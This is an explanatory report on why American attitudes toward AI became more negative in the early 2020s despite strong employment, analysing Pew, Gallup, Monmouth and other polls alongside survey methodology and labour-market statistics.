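# Public opinion on AI in the early 2020s: why attitudes turned more negative while employment stayed strong

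## Background: AI, opinion polls and employment since 2020

Americans grew more negative about artificial intelligence (AI) in the early 2020s. AI is a broad name for computer systems that do tasks that used to need a person, such as writing text, recognising images or ranking job applicants. The standard measure of these attitudes is the Pew concern question, in which the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

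Jobs were easy to find in those years. US unemployment was 3.5% in December 2022 and had hardly changed since March, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It is odd that attitudes to AI became more negative at the same time, because job loss was already among the top reasons that worried people gave Pew in 2021. If people feared AI as a threat to their work, we would expect them to worry less when jobs were plentiful.

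### What the public met, and when

Before 2022 most people met AI without seeing it. Recommendation algorithms picked the next video on YouTube and TikTok and ordered the posts on Facebook. Employers used screening software to sort applications, sometimes badly: by 2018 Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool after its engineers found that it marked down women's CVs. From late 2022 people began, for the first time, to use AI knowingly and in large numbers, as Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, observe in their review of the polling literature. The main events were these:

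- 30 November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose.
- February 2023: Microsoft put a similar chatbot into its search engine, Bing.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months.
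- 2 May 2023: The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, went on strike until 27 September. It wanted, among other things, limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it.
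- 14 July 2023: The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck as well, partly over digital copies of performers, and stayed out until 9 November.
- November 2023: Microsoft began selling large companies an AI assistant that works inside Word, Excel and Outlook.
- 2024: Samsung (January) and Apple (October) added AI tools to their phones, and in May Google began placing AI-written summaries above search results in the United States.

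Pew ran one survey in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the next from 31 July to 6 August 2023, while writers and actors were both on strike. Nearly the whole rise in concern occurred in the eight months between those surveys. ChatGPT's spread, both open letters and the start of both strikes fell in the same period, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of fear for jobs from that of the warnings or the news coverage.

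### How a poll measures a change of opinion

Pew asks its question of a probability panel, a group of people recruited at random so that the results generalise to the whole population with a known margin of error. Pew picks home addresses at random and invites the people who live there. By contrast, anyone can join an opt-in panel, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for answers, and the pollster then adjusts the results to resemble the population.

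Even after adjustment, opt-in samples are less accurate than probability-based panels. Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compared three of each kind in 2021, using the same questionnaire for nearly 30,000 adults in all and checking their answers against 28 official figures on matters such as voting, health and work. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. For adults under 30, on a slightly shorter list of figures, the errors were 3.6 and 11.2 points. Some of the error came from people who clicked "yes" to nearly everything. Among young adults, 15% of those in the opt-in samples answered yes to at least ten of sixteen yes-or-no questions, against 1% or 2% on the probability panels. An opt-in poll about young people and AI is therefore weak evidence. Probability panels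 are also biased. All three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, a sign that they include too many politically engaged people, who may also follow news about AI more closely than other people do.

A margin of error describes how far a poll result may stray from the truth because the pollster surveyed a sample rather than everyone. For a share near one half, in a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*). A sample of 1,067 gives a margin of plus or minus 3 points, the example in Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*. Real margins are somewhat wider because pollsters count hard-to-reach people more heavily, which makes the result less stable. Mahoning Matters reported a margin of 1.6 points for Pew's June 2025 survey of just over 5,000 people, while the formula gives 1.4.

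The change between two polls is subject to the sampling error of both. If each poll has a margin of error of 1.6 points, the margin for the change is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports a 14-point rise in concern between December 2022 and August 2023, far more than sampling error could plausibly explain. Changes of a point or two in later years are within the margin. Margins are wider for subgroups, and a group that makes up 15% of a typical poll, or about 160 people, has a margin of 8 points.

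This arithmetic does not cover errors that come from the question itself. To measure a trend, a poll needs to use the same wording each time and ask similar questions beforehand. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from 2008, when 88% of people who had just rated President Bush said they were dissatisfied with the state of the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. The AI series has a small flaw because its wording has changed. In 2021 Pew introduced the question with a short definition that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". The present wording is plainer, as Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. Pew treats the results as one trend. The harmless examples may have made the 2021 answers slightly less negative, so the exact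 size of the rise since then calls for some caution, but there is little reason to doubt its direction.

Offering the answer "equally concerned and excited" has a larger effect. Kalton and Schuman, in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, reviewed experiments in which only half the sample was offered a middle option. Offering it raised the neutral share by 10% to 20% in one series and by 15% to 49% in another. The extra neutral answers in the first series came proportionately from both sides, so the balance of opinion held steady, but the balance shifted in two of the three experiments in the second. AI polls show the same sensitivity. In 2026, only 9% of Americans chose the positive answer to the Pew concern question. The share was also 9% on the Gallup harm question, in which Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts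 of both. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 34% expected more good and 55% more harm, leaving only about a tenth in neither group. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all three polls, but the first two alone would suggest that very few people are positive about AI.

The meaning of a middle answer is also uncertain. Sturgis (2012), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked follow-up questions of people who had chosen "neither/nor" and found that the vast majority had no opinion and were avoiding saying so. Pew's middle option is different, since a person can sincerely feel both excited and concerned about AI. Even so, some of those who moved from "equally" to "more concerned" in 2023 may have been forming an opinion for the first time.

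The remaining difficulty is that few pollsters have asked the same question about AI in the same way since 2021, though many have asked about it once. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of 218 studies, with some 1,800 questions about AI, and still listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main gaps. Conclusions about how attitudes have changed therefore depend heavily on Pew's series.

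### What the employment figures count

The unemployment rate also comes from a survey. Each month, government interviewers contact about 60,000 households and sort everyone aged 16 and over into three groups, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* explains. People with jobs are employed. People without jobs are unemployed if they could start work and have actively looked for it in the past four weeks, for example by sending an application; reading job advertisements is not enough. These two groups make up the labour force, and everyone else is outside it. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed. The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the population aged 16 and over, excluding the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons.

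People who stop looking for work are not counted in the unemployment rate. If five of the 100 people in a labour force are unemployed and one of the five gives up looking, the rate falls from 5% to about 4% (four out of 99), although nobody has found a job. Something similar happened in November 2026. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reported that the rate slipped to 4.0% while the labour force shrank by about 178,000, and Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reported that participation edged down to 61.8%. A falling participation rate is also ambiguous, because many people outside the labour force are students or pensioners. Since the mid-1990s, typically fewer than one in ten people outside the labour force have said they want a job.

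The unemployment rate also does not measure the quality of work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* classifies anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. A freelance illustrator who loses most of her commissions to an image generator still counts as employed if she keeps one. The bureau's broadest measure, U-6, would include her if she wanted full-time work but could not get it. Besides the unemployed and these involuntary part-time workers, U-6 includes people who want a job and have looked for one in the past year but not in the past month.

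The payroll count, the monthly figure for jobs gained or lost, comes from a separate survey of about 121,000 businesses and government agencies. It counts jobs rather than people, so someone with two jobs appears twice, and it omits the self-employed and nearly all farm workers. It measures monthly changes more precisely than the household survey. A change of roughly 136,000 jobs is statistically significant, compared with 600,000 in the household survey, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Comparing employment from the BLS household and payroll surveys*. The loss of 6,000 jobs that made headlines in November 2026 is therefore statistically indistinguishable from zero. The bureau revises the figures as more returns come in and corrects them once a year against tax records.

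The hiring rate, the number of people hired in a month as a share of all employees, matters most to people who have to find a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* defines a hire as any addition to a payroll, whether full-time, part-time or seasonal, including workers called back after a layoff of more than a week. Hiring can be low even when unemployment is low. Suppose two economies each have 1,000 employees and the same unemployment rate. If 40 people leave their jobs each month in the first and employers hire 40, while 20 leave in the second and employers hire 20, employment is steady in both. But the hiring rate is 4% in the first and 2% in the second, so a graduate or a newly dismissed worker has half as many chances of being hired in the second. People who already have a secure job may notice no difference. The hiring rate doesn't measure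 what the new jobs pay or how many people applied for each.

### The moderation hypothesis

The expectation that good times calm people's fears of machines has a simple economic logic. On the moderation hypothesis, people fear labour-saving technology less when jobs are plentiful, for these reasons:

1. A new technology gives a worker some chance of losing her job.
2. The loss costs her the pay she misses while she searches, plus any cut in pay when she finds something else.
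3. When employers are hiring, the search is shorter and the next job is likely to pay about as well, so the loss costs less.
4. Fear follows the expected cost, which is the chance of the loss multiplied by its size. In good times, therefore, fear should be lower.

Suppose a worker earns $1,000 a week and thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will take her job. If finding a new job would take six weeks, her expected loss is $600. In a slump, when it might take 30 weeks, her expected loss is $3,000. The prediction that workers worry less in a strong job market therefore holds only if the perceived chance of losing a job stays the same. If an impressive new chatbot convinces her that the risk is 50%, her expected loss is $3,000 even with a six-week search, the same as in the slump. Rising concern in a strong job market does not by itself refute the hypothesis, because concern might have risen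 even more in a weak one. A proper test must compare people or places that face the same technology under different job markets.

The hypothesis could also be entirely wrong. People may be judging AI's future effects, which the current unemployment rate does little to predict. When Pew asked in 2024 what AI would do to the number of jobs over the next 20 years, 64% of Americans said there would be fewer. People may also be judging AI's effect on the country rather than on themselves. General job fear is the belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs in the country, while personal job fear is the worry that AI will take or worsen one's own. People can have one without the other. Dreksler and colleagues found that most people in North America and Europe did not expect AI to replace them in the next few years, yet people generally thought it more likely to raise unemployment than to lower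 it. Someone who feels safe at work but fears for everyone else has no reason to be reassured that she could quickly find another job.

People may be worried about the companies that make AI. Their distrust may come from earlier experience with social media and technology companies, and a tight labour market gives them no reason to drop it. A tight labour market also wouldn't ease fears unrelated to work, such as the loss of privacy. In Pew's August 2023 survey, 53% of Americans said that AI does more to hurt than to help people keep their personal information private, and 10% said the reverse.

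Finally, people may indeed weigh the cost of losing a job, much as the hypothesis supposes, but the national unemployment rate may be a poor guide to that cost. People who lose their jobs would take longer to find new ones if hiring were low, or if a technology affected one occupation everywhere at once. A translator replaced by software, for example, would struggle to find another translation job if other employers were buying the same software, even if there were many vacancies for nurses.

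## How much opinion changed, and when

Americans' answers to the Pew concern question shifted sharply once, between December 2022 and August 2023, and have hardly moved since. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six surveys, in per cent:

| Survey dates | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned minus excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
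| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 19 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 23 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 40 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 40 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 43 |

The concerned share rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2026, and 14 of those points came in the eight months before August 2023. Over the next three years it stayed between 50% and 52%. The excited share fell by 3 points between 2021 and 2022, by 5 during those eight months, and by 1 since.

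Most of the newly concerned probably had mixed feelings before. During the jump, the share answering "equally" fell 10 points and the share answering "more excited" fell 5. These net changes could have come from many people moving a single step, some from excited to ambivalent and more from ambivalent to concerned, with few going straight from excited to concerned.

### Which changes exceed sampling error

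A poll's standard error is the typical distance between its result and the result the pollster would get by interviewing everyone. The margin of error is 1.96 times as large. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* people, the standard error is

√(*d* × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *d* is the design effect, the increase in variance that comes from counting some respondents more heavily than others. If *d* is 2, a poll of 10,000 people is only as precise as a simple random sample of 5,000.

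The design effect follows from the published margin. For December 2022, Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2023) lists 11,004 respondents and a margin of 1.4 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 0.93 points. The published margin is 1.5 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 2.2. The same steps for the other surveys give these figures:

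| Survey | Sample | Published margin | Design effect | More concerned | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 1.4 points | 2.2 | 38% | 0.69 points |
| August 2023 | 11,201 | 1.4 points | 2.3 | 52% | 0.72 points |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 1.6 points | 1.3 | 50% | 0.80 points |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 1.8 points | 1.2 | 52% | 0.93 points |

The later surveys are much smaller but only a little less precise, because their samples needed less weighting. In August 2023 Pew invited every active member of its panel and relied on weights to correct the mix of respondents (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2023). In 2025 it invited only some members, chosen so that most groups appeared roughly in proportion to their share of the population (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 2025).

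The standard errors of two independent polls combine in the same way as their margins:

- **December 2022 to August 2023:** √(0.69² + 0.72²) is about 1.0 point. The rise of 14 points is 14 times its standard error, and the 95% range for the true rise runs from 12 to 16 points.
- **June 2025 to June 2026:** √(0.80² + 0.93²) is about 1.2 points. The rise of 2 points is only 1.6 times its standard error, and the range runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4.

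A change is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The 2023 jump easily meets that threshold, but the 2026 rise does not. Concern may still have grown a little in 2026. Pew rounds its results to whole numbers, so the unrounded gap between the reported 50% and 52% could be anywhere from 1 to 3 points, and a 3-point gap would be significant.

The formula overstates the error for 2023 because it treats the polls as independent, but Pew surveys the same panel repeatedly. Of the 12,932 active members in August 2023, all but 571 had joined before the December 2022 survey, so the two samples must have been largely the same people. When the same people answer twice, chance differences in who was sampled largely cancel out. The overlap also means that new recruits cannot account for the jump, so existing members must have changed their answers.

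Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. The cumulative response rate in August 2023 was 3%, counting refusals at recruitment and later dropouts. If panel members differ from everyone else in ways that weighting misses, 52% is too high or too low by an unknown amount. The change between surveys is more reliable than the level, because a constant bias cancels out when we subtract one result from the other.

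### What the change of wording could explain

After 2021, Pew dropped the words "computer programs" from the concern question and moved its short definition of AI to the start of the preceding question, which asked how much people had heard or read about AI. Respondents in 2022, 2023 and 2025 therefore still read the definition's harmless examples just before answering the concern question.

The questions asked before the one about AI changed too. Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2022) shows that in 2021 Pew first asked half the sample whether technology had had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on society, and asked the other half the same about science. Positive answers outnumbered negative ones by 48% to 11% for technology and by 65% to 7% for science. People who had just given a positive answer about science may have then answered slightly more favorably about AI.

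All these differences separate the 2021 survey from the December 2022 one, and concern rose by only one point between them. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the wording, the definition and the preceding question were identical in December 2022 and August 2023, so the new wording explains none of the 14-point jump between those two surveys.

Pew has changed the question's wording since 2021, and with the present wording that year's figure for concern might have been a few points above or below 37%. The early fall in excitement, from 18% to 15%, is harder to interpret. It is nearly four times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance, but it coincided with the change in wording. Excitement may have begun to fade before most people had used a chatbot, or "computer programs" may have sounded more appealing than "AI". December 2022 is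 therefore the safer baseline for measuring the change in opinion.

Two smaller changes affect the later years. Pew conducted the surveys entirely online until mid-2024 and has since interviewed some people by telephone. In June 2025 it interviewed 181 of the 5,023 respondents that way, too few to move the total by more than a fraction of a point. In the questions Pew published from its 2026 survey, the concern question appears without the definition before it. If Pew did leave the definition out, losing those mild examples could have slightly increased concern, which is another reason to give little weight to the 2-point rise that year.

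### Opinion before 2021

Pew's series is too short to show whether Americans had ever been well disposed towards AI. A question from 1987 gives a longer view. Cambridge Reports, a polling firm, asked what effect AI would have on society as a whole if computer scientists "really were able to develop" it. Monmouth University Poll repeated the question in spring 2015, and Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked it once more in the last week of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. The Gallup harm question offers the same three answers but asks about AI as it exists, so its results are only roughly comparable. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) supplies the last row, again in per cent:

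| Survey | More harm | Equal amounts | More good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Reports, 1987 | 39 | 29 | 20 |
| Monmouth, spring 2015 | 42 | 43 | 11 |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | 41 | 46 | 9 |
| Gallup, May 2026 | 39 | 52 | 9 |

About four in ten Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in 1987, and about the same share did in 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell by half over that period, but nearly all of the drop came by 2015, well before chatbots became popular. More people now expect about equal harm and good, and part of that growth may come from people who would once have given no opinion. About 12% chose none of the three answers in 1987, compared with only 4% in 2015.

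The January 2023 Monmouth poll had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points. Combined with the 3.1-point margin in 2015, that gives a margin of about 6.5 points for the change. Monmouth could have missed a rise of 5 points, but probably not one as large as Pew found that summer. The jump may have come after January, but Gallup also found only 40% expecting more harm than good in 2023, so answers to this kind of question may never have jumped.

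The Monmouth and Pew questions bring different things to mind. Monmouth's interviewers described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves" and asked about a future invention. Pew mentioned speech and image recognition and asked about AI in daily life. Perhaps many Americans had always disliked the idea of a thinking machine but did not connect it with the software on their phones until a chatbot answered them in fluent prose. This conjecture would explain why concern about AI in daily life jumped while the expectation of harm from thinking machines stayed at its 2015 level.

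Another comparison over the same period agrees with Pew. In Stevens Institute of Technology's *Stevens TechPulse Report reveals increased pessimism about AI's impact on everyday life* (2023), 38% of adults believed that AI's benefits outweighed its negatives, down from 48% in 2021. Fewer people also expected future uses of AI to have a positive effect on national security (30%, down from 37%), personal safety (32%, down from 37%) and personal privacy (23%, down from 28%). Stevens's two surveys can't show when within those years opinion changed, but they make it unlikely that the jump in Pew's results is an accident of its panel.

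In January 2023, Monmouth found that 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, up from 44% in 2015. The increase is well outside the margin of error, and the 2023 poll came before either of that year's open letters on AI.

### Why Gallup shows a recovery and a relapse

Both main series are almost exactly where they were in 2023, but Gallup's fell much further in between. Pew's concerned share went from 52% in 2023 to 50% in 2025 and back to 52% in 2026. The share answering "more harm" to Gallup's harm question fell from 40% to 31% between 2023 and 2025, then rose to 39%.

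Sampling error does not explain the disagreement. The margin of error on Pew's change from 2023 to 2025 is about 2 points, so concern is very unlikely to have fallen by more than 4 points. Gallup interviewed 3,270 people in 2026. If its 2025 sample was about as large, and if weighting doubled the variance, the margin on its latest change is a little over 3 points, far less than the 8-point rise.

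The more likely reason is that the questions measure different things. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm or good, while Pew asks how people feel about its increasing use. Someone who expected chatbots to do great damage in 2023 and had seen little of it by 2025 could sensibly move from "more harm" to "equal amounts" while still feeling uneasy about where the technology was going.

Answers to some of Pew's own questions support this reading. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) includes a question on whether AI will ever reach a point where people would trust it to make important decisions for them. The share answering "no" fell from 63% in August 2024 to 54% in June 2025, while the concerned share, measured in the same two surveys of the same panel, fell by only one point. The "yes" share stayed at 13%, and the people who stopped answering "no" became unsure. Over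 the same period, the share who wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives rose from 55% to 61%.

The middle answers may add to the difference. More than half of Gallup's respondents choose "equal amounts", compared with 37% who choose the middle answer on Pew's question. If many people are nearly undecided between "equal amounts" and "more harm", a slight change of mood changes a lot of their answers. Although Pew's total has been steady, concern has risen among adults under 30 since 2023 and fallen among people aged 50 to 64.

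Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some support to Gallup's finding that opinion became more negative again. It reports that a growing number of Americans think AI does more harm than good in their daily lives and in education.

### What depends on the wording and what does not

A comparison of surveys from a single year shows how much a result owes to the way the pollster asks. Roser brought together five American surveys from 2026, all with random samples. Besides Pew and Gallup these were:

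- Quinnipiac, which telephoned 1,397 people in March.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which surveyed 1,320 people on a probability panel in June and July.
- Ipsos, which surveyed 2,545 people on its own probability panel in October for ABC News and the *Washington Post*.

In all five surveys, more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. This was true for questions about feelings, about harm, and about whether AI is good or bad for society, both when people answered on a screen and when they spoke to an interviewer. Strong opinions were even more lopsided. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

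The size of the negative lead depends heavily on the question. Concerned people outnumber excited ones by almost six to one on the Pew concern question, and negative answers outnumber positive ones by a little over four to one on the Gallup harm question. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered no middle answer, the ratio is only 1.6 to one. Whether a majority of Americans counts as negative also depends on the wording. The negative share is 52% for Pew, 55% for Quinnipiac and 39% for Gallup.

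The wording of the middle answer also matters. In August 2025, YouGov asked American citizens from its opt-in panel whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. Only 16% chose "neither positive nor negative", while 32% chose one of the two positive answers (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). People who see both harm and good in AI may not feel that "neither" describes their view.

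Gallup and Quinnipiac asked about AI's harm and good within two months of each other, but only Gallup offered a middle option. Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's, and its positive share was 25 points higher. The comparison is rough, because the polls differed in exact wording and one used telephone interviewers. Still, it suggests that when people who answer "equal amounts" have to choose, more of them choose the positive answer than the negative one.

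Most of the 2023 jump on Pew's question came from a fall in the share choosing the middle option. No pollster asked a question without a middle option in the same form both before and after the jump, so we don't know how answers to a forced choice would have changed. The fall in excitement from 15% to 10% and the Stevens result suggest that the balance of opinion became more negative, but perhaps by less than 14 points.

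### In what sense opinion turned more negative

Many Americans who had mixed feelings about AI in daily life came to feel mainly worried about it, and on the national average the worry has lasted. Few were enthusiastic before this shift. In 2021 only 18% were more excited than concerned, and twice as many were more concerned than excited. The share who thought AI does more harm than good was about the same in 2026 as in 2015 or 1987.

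"More concerned than excited" describes the balance of a person's feelings about AI, and many worried people also see some use in it. In June 2025, when half of Americans were more concerned than excited, Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% rated AI's risks to society as high, 25% rated its benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high. In the same survey, 73% said they would let AI help them with everyday tasks at least a little, although only 13% would let it help a lot.

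Concern also rose in a single step rather than steadily, which limits the possible explanations. Growing familiarity with AI, for example, does not fit the timing well. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points between successive surveys, from 26% in December 2022 to 33%, 40% and then 47% in June 2025, but concern rose only during the first of those intervals. It also rose at every level of familiarity that Pew Research Center reported in August 2023, from 31% to 47% among people who had heard a lot and from 39% to 58% among those who had heard a little. People who had heard a lot were less concerned at both dates, so growth in their numbers would, if anything, have held overall concern down.

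However, the level share in Pew's series since 2023 is not good evidence that people's worries have stopped growing. Pew's question records which feeling is stronger, not how strong it is, so a person who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is alarmed in 2026 gives the same answer in both years. There are signs that concern has intensified. Besides the growing wish for control over AI, more Americans now expect it to reduce the number of jobs. When Quinnipiac asked in September 2026 whether future AI systems could threaten human survival, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, compared with 25% and 30% in Monmouth's January 2023 poll. The two pollsters worded their questions differently, and Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" makes it easier to express concern, so part of the gap may be artificial.

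## Which groups and countries became more negative

The national total has stayed flat since 2023 because adults under 30 became more concerned while people aged 50 to 64 became less so. McClain and Park give the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited, in per cent:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
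| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Concern rose by nearly the same amount in every age group between December 2022 and August 2023, ranging from 13 points among the youngest adults to 16 among the two oldest groups. Between 2023 and 2026, it rose another 13 points among adults under 30 but fell 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of American adults and those aged 50 to 64 about a quarter, so the rise added roughly 2.6 points to the national total and the fall subtracted nearly 3.

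### Adults under 30

In 2021, a quarter of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned about AI, the highest share of any age group. By 2026, only 11% were. Among people aged 50 to 64, concern fell between 2023 and 2026, and most of the change was towards mixed feelings. The share who were more excited than concerned rose only from 7% to 8%.

The 8-point rise among adults under 30 from 2025 to 2026 has a margin of error of a little over 5 points if they made up a fifth of McClain and Park's sample and of Pew's the year before. The rise is therefore probably real, but the 3-point dip in 2024 may be due to chance.

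The group's membership also changed between 2021 and 2026, as people in five of its twelve birth years turned 30 and new adults replaced them. But replacement cannot account for much of the change in opinion, so many young Americans must have changed their minds. If only 31% of those who stayed in the group were mainly concerned, the same as the group's 2021 average, about 89% of the newcomers would have had to be mainly concerned to bring the group to 55%.

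Results from Gallup's question about harm confirm the movement with a different panel and wording. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. This age group went from 10 points less negative than the country as a whole in 2023 to 8 points more negative in 2026. The national share fell between 2023 and 2025 while the share among young adults rose, so the whole decline came from older people.

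Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. In Pew's 2024 survey, 61% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, a smaller share than among people in their thirties to early sixties. In 2026, 73% did, about the same as older adults. Under-30s are also the age group most likely to think that AI will be bad for society and for themselves.

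Young people in other countries may also be growing more worried about AI. *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (Horváth, 2026), a Hungarian report on Pew's latest international survey, notes that concern is growing among the young in many places. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports the American result alongside a European Commission finding of the same fear among younger workers.

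### Republicans and Democrats

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Both figures include independents who lean towards the party. By 2026, 56% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, compared with 49% of Republicans. The national share hardly moved in these years, so concern must have fallen among Republicans as it rose among Democrats.

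Americans' trust in their country to regulate AI may depend partly on which party is in power. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in most of the 25 countries studied, supporters of the governing party had more trust than other people in their country's ability to regulate AI.

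Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the change. Republicans are still more likely than other Americans to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who do fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any political group in Gallup's survey. Party loyalty also cannot explain why young people's views changed so much more than their parents' did under the same president.

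### Sex, education and place of residence

In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 12% of American women felt very positive about AI, compared with 25% of men. Among both rural residents and people aged 65 and over, 48% did not trust AI at all, roughly double the share among urban residents and millennials. Morning Consult uses opt-in panels, so the sizes of these gaps are less certain than their direction.

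Pew found similar patterns in its random samples abroad. In many of the 25 countries, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI (47% to 32% in Britain). In about half the countries, people with less education were more concerned than people with more. In several of those countries, they were also less likely to answer the question, so the comparison is rougher.

These are differences at one date. A group can be more negative than another without having changed more, so the differences are weak evidence of which groups accounted for the American jump in 2023.

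### Why more use has not brought more enthusiasm

Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by mid-2025, about double the share in 2023. In Gallup's surveys, the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and both familiarity and negative views grew in every age group.

Yet people with more exposure to AI tend to like it more. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. In many countries, the same is true of people who have heard a lot about it. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Neither group is the same as frequent users of AI, but both probably include many of them.

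Who chose to use AI, and when, partly explains the trends among users and non-users. The first users were mostly people who already liked the idea, and later ones were less keen. Suppose that 20 people in a town of 100 use chatbots. Six of those users are mainly concerned (30%), and so are 32 of the 80 others (40%). Then 30 more people start using chatbots, 11 of whom are concerned. There are now 50 users, 17 of them concerned (34%), and 50 non-users, 21 of them concerned (42%). Concern has risen in both groups, and users are still less concerned than non-users, although nobody has changed their mind.

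The town's total stays at 38 under such sorting, so sorting cannot explain the national jump. But it does mean that more use would not necessarily make the country more positive, even if users are more positive now, because they may have been positive before they started.

People don't always choose to use AI, either. They see Google's AI summaries whether or not they want them, and an employer may install an assistant in everyone's word processor. In YouGov's August 2025 survey of nine Western countries, 54% to 71% of workers and students had used AI for their job or studies, and 13% to 22% did so every day. Some of them may have felt they had to keep up with colleagues or classmates.

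People who willingly use AI can still think that other people's use does damage. A student who saves an evening by using a chatbot benefits herself, but all students suffer if employers stop trusting student essays. Young Americans fit this description fairly well. Most say they use chatbots, and they are as likely to say the tools hurt their own creativity as help it.

### AI experts and the public

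The people who work on AI know it best, and their feelings are close to the reverse of the public's. Pew asked AI experts and the American public the same question. *Americans see lots of reasons to worry about AI, Pew survey finds* reports that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public. Among the public, 51% were more concerned than excited.

Both the public and the experts named inaccurate information, the impersonation of real people and the misuse of personal data as dangers. The public was far more concerned than the experts about job loss.

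There is little evidence that experts are more positive about AI because they know more, or that the public would worry less if it knew more. Americans who have heard a lot about AI are less concerned than those who have heard a little, but even they are far gloomier than the experts. Having heard a lot is still far from expertise, but experts also differ from the public in ways unrelated to knowledge. They chose the field, usually because they found it promising, and many earn their living from it. An illustrator and an AI engineer could agree on everything an image generator can do and still feel differently about its spread.

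### How the international surveys reached people

Comparing countries is harder than comparing Americans over time, because pollsters reach people in different ways. The main surveys are these:

- Ipsos questions people in about 30 countries, mostly through online panels. In poorer countries such panels over-represent people who are educated, urban and well off.
- Pew's 2025 survey, the one by Poushter and colleagues, used random samples in 25 countries. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 of them and visited them at home in ten others, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Australians and most Americans answered online as members of probability panels.
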